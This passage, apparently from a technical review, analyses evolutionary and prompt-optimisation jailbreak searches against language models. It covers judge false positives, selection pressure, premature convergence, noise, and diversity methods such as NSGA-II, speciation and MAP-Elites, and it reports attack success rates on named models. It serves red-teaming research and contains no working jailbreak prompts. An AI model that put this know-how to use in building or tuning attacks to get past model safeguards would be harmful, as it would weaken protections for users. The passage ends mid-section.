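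*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It tested four judges on replies from several attacks and models, and their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. But people labelled only replies that a StrongREJECT classifier had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the clear refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result describes accuracy on difficult replies, not on everything a search produces.

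The paper also describes 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the percentages for those counts are reversed. The counts are probably right, because the paper notes that labels become rarer as harmfulness increases. If so, about 78% of the replies the classifier had flagged were harmless.

### How selection multiplies a judge's mistakes

A judge that is usually right can still mislead a search, because the search gives it many chances to be wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a simple formula. If a judge wrongly passes a failed reply with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success among K failed replies is

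1 − (1 − f)^K

With JADES's false-positive rate of 5.8%, the chance of at least one false positive is 45% after 10 harmless replies and 95% after 50. A search that stops at its first apparent success could therefore report a high success rate on a model that never gave a harmful answer.

The judge's errors in an evolutionary search are unlikely to be independent. Similar prompts tend to get similar replies, so the judge may repeat one mistake rather than make new ones, which could make the formula too pessimistic at first. But when the judge's verdicts set the fitness, a prompt whose reply is wrongly marked as a successful jailbreak scores well and produces offspring. Later generations may then produce more replies with the feature that caused the mistake.

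Different attacks can also produce different kinds of reply, with different error rates. If a share α of an attack's replies are real successes, the judge reports

α × TPR + (1 − α) × FPR

where TPR is the share of real successes that it accepts and FPR the share of failures. Suppose that attack A really succeeds 30% of the time and attack B 20%, and that the judge accepts 90% of real successes from both. If it also accepts 2% of A's failures but 20% of B's, it reports 28.4% for A and 34% for B, and the weaker attack looks stronger.

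*A Coin Flip for Safety* finds this problem in practice with Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a prompt and keeps the reply a judge rates most likely to be harmful. With 10,000 tries, even a 0.1% false positive rate would give about ten false successes per request. The paper concludes that Best-of-N benefits disproportionately from judge errors. It also tests a version of GCG that uses the judge's score to guide each step, and warns that such an attack may learn to exploit the judge. An evolutionary search that uses a judge's score as its fitness carries the same risk.

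To correct for false positives, the paper multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision. If the reported rate is 80% and people confirm half of the declared successes, the corrected rate is 40%. The corrected rate leaves out any real successes that the judge missed.

Another safeguard is to have people assess the final replies. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026), which describes an evolutionary attack on reasoning models, uses five raters and counts a success when at least three agree. By this measure, the attack succeeded 88% of the time on o1-mini and 84% on o3-mini. Across the tested models, success rates based on human ratings were slightly lower than those from language-model judges, so most of the attack's reported success seems to be real.

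Repeating the automated test is a weaker check, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. *LatentBreak* (2025) treats the HarmBench classifier as reliable partly because success rates varied little over three runs.

### Ordinary prompt optimisers with a danger score

In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) show how much the score affects what the search finds. They took three optimisers from DSPy, an open-source framework that developers use to improve prompts for ordinary tasks, and gave them a harmful objective. GPT-5.1 rated each reply from 0, for a clear refusal, to 1, for detailed help with serious harm. The optimisers searched for a system prompt that raised the average rating over 150 questions.

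| Condition | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.090 | 0.215 | 0.046 | 0.645 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.746 | 0.581 | 0.103 | 0.704 |
| GEPA | 0.477 | 0.469 | 0.236 | 0.734 |
| SIMBA | 0.792 | 0.623 | 0.347 | 0.774 |

*GEPA* (2025) describes an evolutionary search in which a language model mutates prompts after reflecting on how they performed, and selection keeps the prompts that do best on different examples.

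SIMBA (Stochastic Introspective Mini-Batch Ascent) works in much the same way. It keeps a pool of candidates, favours those with high average scores as parents, and creates new candidates by copying a parent and adding a rule or a successful example. It has no crossover. SIMBA concentrates on questions where its attempts received very different scores, so it benefits from a graded judge that can distinguish a poor reply from a slightly better one.

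MIPROv2 isn't evolutionary. According to DSPy's documentation, it drafts many instructions, tests combinations of them, and trains a surrogate model on the results to improve later proposals.

Shamsi and colleagues rank SIMBA as strongest, followed by GEPA and then MIPROv2. SIMBA scored highest on all four models, but MIPROv2 beat GEPA on Qwen and Llama. The results are also not a fair comparison of the algorithms, because the optimisers ran at different effort settings, with GEPA on "light" and MIPROv2 on "medium".

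GPT-5.1 both guided the search and scored the result. It comes from a different company than the four targets, so no model judged its own replies, but the optimisers could still have found prompts that exploit GPT-5.1's scoring mistakes. Shamsi and colleagues checked only 25 ratings by hand, fewer than two per combination of model and condition. They also don't make clear whether the final test used new questions.

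An average danger score can't be read as an attack success rate either, because Claude's 0.347 could mean that about a third of its replies were fully dangerous or that nearly all were borderline. The optimisers also changed the system prompt, which a developer controls but an ordinary user of a chat service normally can't edit.

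## Why does the search stall or converge too early?

A search has stalled when its best score stops rising even though better candidates exist. One cause is premature convergence, in which the descendants of an early high-scoring candidate fill the population and crossover has nothing different left to combine. A search can also stall with a varied population if all the candidates score the same or if chance determines which one scores highest.

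### How the scale of the score sets selection pressure

AutoDAN picks parents with a softmax, so it chooses between two prompts with scores S₁ and S₂ in the ratio

exp(S₁) / exp(S₂) = exp(S₁ − S₂)

A gap of 5 in log-likelihood makes the higher-scoring candidate about 148 times as likely to be drawn as the other, while a gap of one judge point makes it about 2.7 times as likely. In a population of 20 where one candidate leads the other 19 by the same amount, the leader is drawn 89% of the time with a gap of 5 and 12.5% of the time with a gap of 1.

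The units of the score therefore matter. A judge's verdicts mean the same thing on any scale, but the softmax treats them very differently:

| Scale of the judge | Size of the same gap | Ratio | Leader's share of draws (population of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 5.5% |
| 0 to 10 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 12.5% |
| 0 to 100 | 10 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.9% |

When the scores are on a very small scale, softmax selection picks the highest-scoring prompt only slightly more often than a random candidate, and when the scale is very large, nearly every child in the next generation has the same parent. A programmer can correct for this by dividing every score by a constant before the softmax, but AutoDAN's published formula has no such constant.

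Log-likelihood gaps also tend to grow with the length of the compliant opening, because the score adds up one term per token. If one prompt makes every token 10% more likely than another prompt does, it makes a 10-token opening 2.6 times as likely (1.1¹⁰) and a 50-token opening 117 times as likely (1.1⁵⁰). In practice the gap grows more slowly, since a model that has started the opening can often predict the rest easily. But AutoDAN's openings restate the request, so selection may be stronger for long requests than for short ones for no useful reason.

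Choosing parents in direct proportion to fitness makes selection weaker as the population improves. A candidate that scores 2 is twice as likely to be chosen as one that scores 1, but with the same one-point gap, a candidate that scores 10 is only about 1.1 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 9.

### Selection by order alone

Tournament selection, which Open Sesame uses, avoids these problems because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) notes that rescaling the fitness doesn't affect tournament selection, and that larger tournaments increase selection pressure.

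Rank selection sorts the population and gives each rank a fixed chance of becoming a parent. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (1991), show that it gives exactly the same results on average as tournaments of two if the chances fall in even steps from the best candidate to zero for the worst. In both schemes, the best candidate initially gets about two offspring per generation. Goldberg and Deb count this steady, controllable pressure among the attractions of ranking.

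The drawback of selecting by rank is that it ignores the size of a prompt's lead. A prompt that makes the compliant opening 1,000 times as likely as the runner-up does gets no more offspring than one that barely comes first. This discards useful information when the score is reliable, but it limits the effect of a mistakenly high score when it isn't.

### How quickly one candidate takes over

Rudolph, in *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules*, describes a common way to compare selection methods. The takeover time is the expected number of rounds of selection before copies of the best candidate fill the population, starting from a single copy. For tournaments of size k in a population of N, Goldberg and Deb estimate it as

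(ln N + ln ln N) / ln k

Let Q be the share of the population that isn't a copy of the best candidate. A tournament selects any other candidate only if none of the k entrants is such a copy, so Q becomes Q^k in the next generation. The formula estimates the time Q takes to fall from 1 − 1/N to 1/N.

With N = 20 and k = 2, the estimate is (3.00 + 1.10) / 0.69, or about six generations. Applying the rule step by step gives the same answer:

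| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share held by the best candidate | 5% | 10% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 81% | 96% |

Tournaments of four would halve the time to three generations.

Goldberg and Deb also analyse a case that matches softmax selection. If the scores are spread evenly over a range of c, takeover takes about (N ln N) / c generations, or 60 / c for a population of 20. That is about 60 generations for a range of 1, about seven for a range of 9 (as on a judge's scale from 1 to 10), and just over one for log-likelihoods spread over 50 units.

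A larger population delays takeover, but how much depends on the selection method. *Genetic Algorithms and the Search for Viable String Vacua* (2014), a physics application, notes that takeover time for a population of N typically grows as N log N when fitness directly sets the chance of selection, but only as log N with tournaments. Doubling the population from 20 to 40 raises the estimate from 5.9 to 7.2 generations for tournaments, and from 6.7 to 16.4 for a softmax over a range of 9.

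All these estimates assume selection without mutation or crossover. In a real search, mutation keeps producing new variants, so the population fills with close relatives of the leader rather than exact copies. Goldberg and Deb suggest using the takeover time as a guide to how long a search can run before it explores mainly through mutation. By that measure, Open Sesame, with 10 to 30 suffixes and tournaments of two, would depend mainly on mutation after roughly five to seven of its 100 generations. This may partly explain why its larger query budgets made so little difference.

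The formula also describes average behaviour, and a small population can lose its best candidate by chance. Rudolph notes that the takeover time loses its meaning if this can happen. In a population of 20, filling the next generation with tournaments of two takes 40 random draws, and the chance that none of them picks the single best candidate is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. Elitism removes this risk by always carrying the best candidate into the next generation.

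Deleting weak candidates adds selection pressure too. Goldberg and Deb examine Genitor, a program that adds one child at a time and deletes the worst member of the population to make room. Even if Genitor chose parents at random, the best candidate's share would at first grow about 2.7-fold per generation, compared with twofold for tournaments of two. They suspect that Genitor's designer turned to large or multiple populations because of premature convergence. EvoJail also selects through deletion, since it adds ten children to its ten parents and keeps the best ten of the 20.

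### Plateaus

A yes-or-no score on a single request leaves all failures tied, a flat region known as a plateau. Until the first success, the program is sampling blindly around its starting prompts. If each new candidate works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in q queries is

1 − (1 − p)^q

If each query has a probability p = 0.001 of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 queries, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. A search with a budget of 42 replies, like ForgeDAN's, would succeed about 4% of the time. Breeding can't improve these odds, but better starting prompts can, because they raise p.

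A judge's mistakes do the most damage here. If the judge wrongly passes one failure in 100, a search with p = 0.001 will meet about ten false successes for every real one, so the first apparent success has only about a 1 in 11 chance of being real.

The selection method affects how quickly the first successful prompt takes over the population. If the program keeps searching after a success and chooses parents in proportion to a score of 0 or 1, that prompt becomes the only possible parent and takes over in one generation. Before the first success, the same rule can't choose parents because it divides by a total fitness of zero. In a population of 20, a softmax over the same scores would give the successful prompt 12.5% of the draws, and tournaments of two would give it about 10%.

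Averaging over many requests produces more possible scores but doesn't always remove the plateau. A suffix that works on 1% of requests will score zero on a random sample of 50 about 61% of the time, which is the same score as a suffix that never works.

### Convergence without any selection pressure

A population can become uniform even on a plateau, where all candidates are equally fit. When the program draws 20 parents at random from 20 such candidates, it picks some more than once and misses about 36% of them, so the next generation descends from only about 13. Biologists call this random loss genetic drift. The chance that two members come from different original candidates falls by 5% per generation, so it halves in about 14 generations. The search then explores variants of a few prompts that survived by chance.

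*Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) measures drift by the number of generations a population takes to become uniform when every candidate has the same fitness. Under some selection methods, the population never becomes uniform. One of these is stochastic universal sampling, which gives each candidate a slice of a wheel in proportion to its fitness, spins the wheel once, and picks all the parents at equally spaced points around it. When fitness is equal, every candidate becomes a parent exactly once, so selection loses no candidates. Spinning the wheel separately for each parent could pick one candidate many times and another not at all. Switching from separate spins to stochastic universal sampling requires no extra queries.

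### When the best candidate is partly lucky

When a program scores candidates on random requests, as Open Sesame does, luck can account for much of the top score. Suppose 20 suffixes all work on exactly half of all requests, and the program tests each on 50 random requests. The standard error of each score is

√( 0.5 × 0.5 / 50 ) ≈ 0.071

The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the apparent winner scores about 63%, which is 13 points above its true rate purely by chance.

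The bias grows if the program stores old scores and keeps comparing new candidates with them. After 100 generations it has scored 2,000 candidates, and the highest score would be about 74% even if none of them were better than the first. A plot of the best score so far would rise steadily even though the candidates had not improved. Testing the winner on 50 new requests would take only 50 more queries and would bring its expected score back to 50%.

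Halving the bias takes four times as many queries per candidate. *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments* examines the trade-off between the number of candidates and the effort put into evaluating each one. In this example, one generation uses 1,000 queries. Using them to test 100 suffixes with 10 requests each would let the program try five times as many suffixes, but the apparent winner would score roughly 88% if all were equally good.

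Noise also weakens selection between candidates that really differ. If one suffix works on 60% of requests and another on 50%, the better one wins about 84% of comparisons that use 50 requests each, counting a tie as half a win. In a population with one suffix at 60% and 19 at 50%, Goldberg and Deb's equation for tournaments with an uncertain winner gives about nine generations for the better suffix to take over, instead of six without noise. Miller and Goldberg give a general model of this loss for tournaments of different sizes in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, and confirm it on a simple test problem.

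Slower takeover can help because it leaves more time to try other candidates. In *Selection in the Presence of Noise*, Branke and Schmidt observe that noise often has much the same effect as the randomness designers build into selection. A search with noisy scores may therefore need less built-in randomness.

### Steady and erratic candidates

Noise can also change which candidate the search prefers. Suppose a judge scores one reply per candidate from 1 to 10. A steady prompt always gets 5, while an erratic one gets 10 a fifth of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 2.8. Selection in proportion to fitness favours the steady prompt. But if the program keeps only the top 10% of candidates, copies of the erratic prompt that scored 10 can fill every place.

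Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011), in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, prove results of this kind for a very large population without mutation. Proportional selection favours the candidate with the highest average score, while keeping the top 10% favours the one with the highest 90th percentile. They also point out that if the scores are transformed first, proportional selection favours the highest average transformed score. For a softmax, that is the average of exp(score), which is about 148 for the steady prompt and 4,400 for the erratic one, so a softmax strongly favours the erratic prompt.

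They also ran simulations of a dice game in which players add up their rolls, but lose everything if they roll a 4. The candidates were rules for stopping at 10, 16 or 22 points. Keeping the top 10% consistently led to a population that stopped at 22, and keeping the top half led to one that stopped at 10. Proportional selection tended towards 16.

A tester who wants to know how often a prompt works on one try needs its average success rate, but the search may have selected for something else. An erratic jailbreak might still be good enough for an attacker who can retry.

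### What AutoDAN's stalled search suggests

In the search Liu and colleagues plotted, AutoDAN-GA's loss levelled off while the hierarchical version's kept falling. Premature convergence is a more likely cause than ties or noise, because the target likelihood is finely graded and doesn't vary between runs on the same prompt. AutoDAN-GA applies softmax selection to summed log-likelihoods in every round, but GPT-4 rewrites a child only about once in six or seven rounds, so variety can disappear much faster than mutation restores it.

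The hierarchical version's word rounds may help by introducing new wordings, as Liu and colleagues argue. But those rounds also skip parent selection. A full 100-round search applies softmax selection about 17 times, compared with 100 times in AutoDAN-GA, so the hierarchical version might converge later simply because it selects less often. Running AutoDAN-GA with weaker selection would help separate the two explanations, as would counting the different sentences left in each population, which the paper doesn't report.

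Stagnation also seems to have cost few successes overall, since the two versions' phrase-list success rates were close on all three models.

AutoDAN performed poorly against Llama 2 with a robust system prompt, which Liu and colleagues compared to a vanishing gradient. Low likelihoods alone can't explain a stall under softmax selection. If the system prompt lowered every candidate's log-likelihood by 10, the differences between them would stay the same, and so would each one's chance of becoming a parent. The comparison works only if the system prompt also shrinks those differences, so that no rewording changes the score much. Alternatively, the likelihood may have kept rising without getting high enough for the model to comply.

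### Changing the mutation rate during the search

More mutation can restore some of the variety a population has lost. *Genetic Algorithms and the Search for Viable String Vacua* describes temporarily raising the mutation rate after premature convergence. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface*, from May 2026, applies a similar idea to jailbreak search, but uses the best score as the trigger instead of the population's variety.

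The search keeps 10 candidates, chooses parents in tournaments of three, and runs for at most three generations. A judge scores each reply from 0 to 5. Every candidate has nine parts, and the mutation rate is the chance of replacing each part of a child. The rate starts at its minimum of 0.1. After each generation, it rises by 0.1 if the best score hasn't improved, up to a maximum of 0.3, and otherwise falls by 0.1 unless it is already at the minimum. At the lowest rate, 39% of children have no mutated parts, compared with 4% at the highest.

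The researchers compared this rule with three other schedules on a subset of AdvBench, using Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode as the target:

| Mutation rate | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 100% | 206 seconds |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 90% | 296 seconds |
| Falling along a cosine curve | 90% | 289 seconds |
| Random in each generation | 88% | 562 seconds |

The adaptive rule did best on both measures, but the evidence that adaptation was the reason is weak. If the test used the same 50 requests as the main experiment, the lead over the fixed rate is five requests, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The full method also scored 96% on this model in the paper's main results, so its success rate varies by a few points.

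The rule also has little time to work, since it can change the rate only once or twice in three generations. In a separate cost test on five requests, three searches finished within 16 calls to the target. With 10 candidates per generation, that was too early for a changed rate to have affected any candidate. Early takeover isn't much of a threat in such a short search either, because Goldberg and Deb's formula gives a takeover time of 2.9 generations for a population of 10 and tournaments of three.

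A second experiment, on o1-mini, is harder to reconcile with the paper's explanation. The full method succeeded on 90% of requests, compared with 60% without the adaptive mutation rate and 80% without the multi-generation search. The rate can't adapt within a single generation, so the 80% version lacked both features. Removing only the adaptive rate should not have been worse than removing both, especially since the search always keeps its best candidate. The paper doesn't state how many requests this test used or what mutation rate replaced the adaptive one.

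The comparison of the four schedules also omits a fixed rate of 0.1, which is where the adaptive rule starts. Many searches may end before the adaptive rate changes, so its low starting value could explain some of its advantage over the fixed rate of 0.2.

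## How can the search keep several different solutions alive?

When a search selects prompts on a single score, the population tends to fill with variants of one good prompt, a problem called premature convergence. The search can counter this by scoring candidates on more than one objective, making them compete mainly with similar candidates, or keeping an archive with a separate place for each type of prompt.

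### Why testers want variety

Suppose a search returns 50 working prompts that all use the same trick. If the developers train the model to refuse that trick, all 50 prompts stop working and the model looks safe, but it still has other weaknesses that the search results didn't include. A tester therefore needs to know how many different kinds of prompt work, even though an attacker needs only one working prompt.

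Variety also matters when developers use the prompts for training. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) notes that an attacker that repeats similar attacks gives the defending model a narrower range of failures to learn from.

### How to measure variety

Researchers use several measures, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Measure | What it computes | How it can mislead |
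|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Short word sequences that prompts share | Paraphrases count as different |
| Embedding distance | Average distance between all pairs of prompts | Two distant tricks can beat ten closer ones |
| Near-duplicates | Pairs above a similarity cutoff | Paraphrases can fall just below the cutoff |
| Clusters | Dense groups of similar prompts | The count depends on the settings and omits one-off prompts |
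| Strategy labels | Named strategies that appear | Anything the list doesn't distinguish counts as the same |

The average embedding distance handles paraphrases better than word overlap does, but it can score a set of prompts that uses two tricks higher than a set that uses ten. Suppose a search finds ten prompts, five using one trick and five using another, with a distance of 0 within each group and 0.8 between the groups. Of the 45 pairs, 25 join different groups, so the average is 25 × 0.8 / 45 ≈ 0.44. Ten prompts with ten different tricks, each 0.4 from all the others, would average 0.40.

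One trick applied to 50 requests can also look varied because the requests differ. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) addresses this by measuring how each successful prompt differs from the prompt it started from. Conversely, *RedTopic* (2025) finds that some methods score high on variety of words and sentences but keep returning to the same harmful topics. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) likewise warns that varied embeddings don't guarantee varied attack styles or risk categories.

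Tava's experiment shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It used reinforcement learning, not evolution, to train one language model to attack another. Over three runs, the average embedding distance between attacks written for the same request fell by 37% to 39%, while the share of requests on which the first attack worked rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The attacks grew longer, to about twice their original length in two runs, and longer attacks tended to have closer embeddings even before training. Among pairs of attacks of similar length, the distance fell by only 28% to 32%. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which may exaggerate the fall.

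The first and third runs ended up about equally narrow by embedding distance, with 64% and 62% of their original spread, but their strategy labels differed. One family of strategies accounted for 79% of the first run's successful attacks and only 32% of the third's. The two measures aren't fully comparable, because the labels cover successful attacks from training and the distances cover all attacks in a separate test. The labels are also crude. A program assigned each attack to the most similar of seven short descriptions, so an attack that combined two techniques still got one label.

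### Selecting on two scores at once

A reply can be harmful but barely relate to the request, or stay on topic without helping. *BlackDAN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each prompt two scores. The first is the log-probability that Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies unsafe content, assigns to the reply being unsafe. The second is the similarity between the embeddings of the reply and the request. The first score should be low for on-topic refusals, which can score high on similarity.

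The simplest way to use two scores is to add them, but then someone has to decide how much harmfulness is worth how much relevance. BlackDAN instead uses NSGA-II (Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II), which needs no such exchange rate. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Here are five candidates:

| Candidate | Harmfulness | Relevance | Dominated by | Front |
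|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | None | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | None | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | None | 1 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | B | 2 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.3 | B, C and D | 3 |

The first front, also called the Pareto front, contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates, which here means A, B and C. Once those are removed, nothing dominates D, so D forms the second front and E forms the third. A scores much higher than E on harmfulness but doesn't dominate it, because E is slightly more relevant. Adding the two scores would put D (1.2) ahead of A (1.1), but NSGA-II ranks A higher because no candidate beats it on both scores.

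In each generation, BlackDAN makes children by swapping sentences between parents and replacing words with synonyms. It then sorts parents and children together and fills the next population one front at a time. When a front is too large for the remaining places, it keeps the candidates with the greatest crowding distance. For a candidate P, this is

d(P) = Σ (next − previous) / (highest − lowest)

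where the sum covers the objectives, "next" and "previous" are the scores of P's two neighbours when the front is sorted by that objective, and the divisor is the front's whole range. Suppose the first front also contains F, with scores of 0.65 and 0.75, and only three places are left:

d(B) = (0.9 − 0.65) / 0.5 + (0.75 − 0.2) / 0.7 ≈ 1.29

d(F) = (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.7) / 0.7 ≈ 0.89

A and C are at the ends of the front and have a neighbour on only one side. NSGA-II normally treats their crowding distance as infinite, so they stay. B takes the third place and F drops out because F's neighbours are closer than B's.

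This keeps the scores varied, but not necessarily the prompts. Two paraphrases with different scores count as far apart, while two unrelated tricks with the same scores count as crowded. EvoJail, which balances success against fluency, has a similar limit. Selecting on several objectives prevents one kind of score from dominating the selection, but it doesn't reward a prompt for using a new idea.

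### What BlackDAN achieved in 2024

Wang and colleagues compared BlackDAN with PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's replies, and with DeepInception, which uses a hand-designed template. Each cell gives the success rate measured with a list of refusal phrases, then the rate measured by a GPT-4 judge, with scores of at least 5 out of 10 counted as successes.

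| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna-7b | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 5.2% / 4.0% | 62.1% / 41.9% | 51.3% / 34.0% | 48.1% / 30.0% |
| DeepInception | 77.5% / 31.2% | 92.7% / 41.5% | 68.5% / 40.0% | 61.9% / 22.7% |
| BlackDAN | 95.4% / 93.8% | 97.5% / 96.0% | 75.9% / 44.8% | 71.4% / 28.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that BlackDAN has the highest scores on all four models tested, which are now obsolete, but PAIR scored slightly higher with the judge on GPT-4. The judge rejected about 60% of the GPT-4 replies that passed the phrase list, which is surprising for a method designed to avoid irrelevant replies. It is unclear from the paper whether the search ran on GPT-4 directly or reused prompts evolved on an open model, and reused prompts could explain the gap.

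The second objective may have added little to the success rate. When BlackDAN optimized only for harmfulness in a separate experiment, it reached 93.1% on Llama 2, compared with 95.4% for the two-objective version. Wang and colleagues don't measure how varied the final prompts were, so it is unclear whether the method found several weaknesses or one.

### Competing within a species

Speciation divides a population of prompts into groups of similar candidates, called species, and makes each candidate compete for a place mainly within its own group. A strong prompt can then displace similar prompts, but not a weaker prompt of a different kind.

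Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, added this to ToxSearch, their search for questions that draw toxic replies. The new version, ToxSearch-S, measures the distance between two prompts as

distance = 0.7 × (1 − sim) / 2 + 0.3 × r

where sim is the similarity of the prompts' embeddings and r, from 0 to 1, is the difference between the replies' scores on eight kinds of offensive content. If two prompts have a similarity of 0.6 and their replies differ by 0.1, the distance is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. With a similarity of 0.2, it would be 0.31.

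The fittest member of each species is its leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance is below 0.25, and otherwise goes into a reserve of up to 500 prompts. When the reserve contains at least five similar prompts, they become a new species. The reserve gives an unusual prompt time to produce offspring before it has to compete.

Each species can hold 25 prompts, and the program removes the weakest ones beyond that limit. Two species merge if their leaders are less than 0.25 apart. If a species has supplied parents for seven generations without improving its best score, the program freezes it and uses the budget for other species.

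### What speciation gained and cost

Over five runs of 50 generations, ToxSearch-S reached a peak toxicity of 0.73, against 0.47 for the original, and its prompts covered more topics. Each run produced between 12 and 28 species, and the species' leaders were about twice as far apart as prompts within a species. Shelar and Desell call these results preliminary. They matched the number of generations but don't report whether both versions tested the same number of prompts. They also mention a maximum score of 1.0, which doesn't fit a peak of 0.73.

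The advantage disappeared in a larger study. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) ran each method seven times and compared them at 1,000 scored prompts. It also included RainbowPlus, which keeps an archive arranged by risk category and attack style. RainbowPlus had the highest median peak and ToxSearch-S the lowest, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The reported effect size implies that the original ToxSearch had the higher peak in 38 of the 49 possible pairings of its runs with ToxSearch-S runs.

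ToxSearch-S's scores also rose more slowly. The sum of its best-so-far scores over the whole search was significantly lower than either competitor's. Shelar and Desell describe this as a less toxic path to a similar peak, but a tester with a limited budget would have to wait longer for the strongest examples.

The study measured variety among the 50 most toxic prompts from each run in two ways, and the results conflicted. Every RainbowPlus run had a greater average embedding distance than any run of the other two methods, but ToxSearch-S had significantly more clusters than RainbowPlus. The clustering method, DBSCAN, finds dense groups and leaves out isolated prompts, so 50 prompts that all used different ideas would produce no clusters. A low cluster count can therefore mean either very little variety or a great deal.

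Shelar and Desell conclude that variety has several dimensions and that no single number captures it. Their evidence for speciation itself is weaker. ToxSearch-S scored higher than the original ToxSearch on both measures of variety, but neither difference was statistically significant with seven runs per method.

### Keeping the best of each type

An archive can protect variety more directly. MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, sorts candidates into a grid of types chosen in advance and keeps the highest-scoring one in each cell. Candidates compete only within their own cell, so the best candidate of one type is kept even if candidates of other types score much higher.

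Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, applied this to four models with a grid of six strategies, six text encodings and six length ranges, or 216 cells. Each individual is a description from which the program builds a prompt, so mutation can change the strategy or the encoding without breaking the text. The search selects parents from the archive through tournaments of three. On three of the models, it ran for 30 generations of 30 prompts, a total of 900 prompts, or about four per cell. On the fourth, an open coding model, it ran for 20 generations.

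The search filled 36 of the 216 cells (16.7%) and stopped filling new ones around generation 20. Some of the empty cells may be impossible to fill, because a given strategy and encoding may always produce prompts of about the same length. A filled cell may not contain a working jailbreak, because the first prompt of any type enters an empty cell even if the model refuses it. The 16.7% therefore measures how many types of prompt the search tried, not how many weaknesses it found.

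Judged by their best scores, all six strategies worked on the coding model, which had no dedicated safety training. Two strategies worked on GPT-4o-mini and two on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but not the same two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave only ambiguous replies, which all scored 0.4, so no strategy looked better than another. An archive can keep different candidates alive on a plateau like this, but it gives the search no basis for choosing which of them to improve.

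These results are better evidence of which prompt styles a model engages with than of what harmful information it would reveal, because every prompt contained the same vague placeholder instead of a specific harmful request, and replies were scored using a list of refusal phrases. Mitra checked 50 replies by hand and estimated that the list misjudged about 12% of them, mostly by counting ambiguous replies as refusals.

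### EvoFlint's archive of conversation plans

A fixed grid needs a list of types, and attack styles don't divide neatly into a list. *EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses fixed categories only for the kind of harm. Within each of six risk categories, it compares strategies by the embeddings of their descriptions. A strategy is a plan for a multi-turn conversation, and a language model writes the messages as the conversation proceeds.

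Each strategy has two fitness scores: the share of its test conversations that lead to a violation, and the severity of the worst reply in any of them. Under the second score, a strategy that gets a partial answer in the fourth turn and then a refusal ranks above one that gets only refusals, although neither leads to a violation.

EvoFlint uses novelty search with local competition to decide which strategies enter its archive. A strategy's novelty is its average distance from its nearest neighbours in the same category, and its local rank is based on how its fitness compares with theirs. A new strategy enters unless an existing one dominates it on these two measures. This rule can admit unusual strategies that are only modestly successful, and it usually keeps out close copies of common ones.

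After five generations against GPT-4o, the archive held 39 strategies, with between 4 and 10 in each category. Each category had room for 15, so space wasn't limiting the archive at the end. With 15 new strategies per category in each generation and three conversations for each strategy, the search would require 1,350 conversations of up to ten turns.

Qiao and colleagues then used the archive to map where each model fails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 35.8% of the 159 test requests from *HarmBench*, but its rate by category ranged from 0% for chemical and biological harm to 91% for cybercrime. GPT-5.4 averaged 59.7%, with category rates between 36% and 88%. The overall rate doesn't show these differences, which a safety team needs to know when deciding what to fix.

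The 0% is not proof of safety. If the category contained about 26 requests, the average, a true success rate of 11% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. Qiao and colleagues also note that their search reached its budget limit before it had clearly stopped finding new strategies.

There is less evidence on variety. Qiao and colleagues set out to test whether the conversations differ in wording and structure, but they measure neither and instead report the number of strategies and describe examples. The paraphrase problem also recurs, because the program assesses novelty from a strategy's description, and two strategies with different descriptions could lead to nearly the same conversation.

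EvoFlint creates 35% of its candidates by revising a strategy after reading its transcripts, 35% by changing one without that feedback, 20% by crossover and 10% from scratch. Qiao and colleagues say the exact split isn't important. They may be right, since small changes to such percentages often make little difference, but they report no experiment with another split. Even if they are right, that wouldn't show that any of the four methods could be left out.

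### How thinly to spread the budget

Keeping many types alive leaves fewer queries for each. Suppose every niche (a species or a cell) contains one weakness, and reaching it takes five improvements in a row. If each query has a 5% chance of producing the next improvement, a budget of 1,000 queries gives these results:

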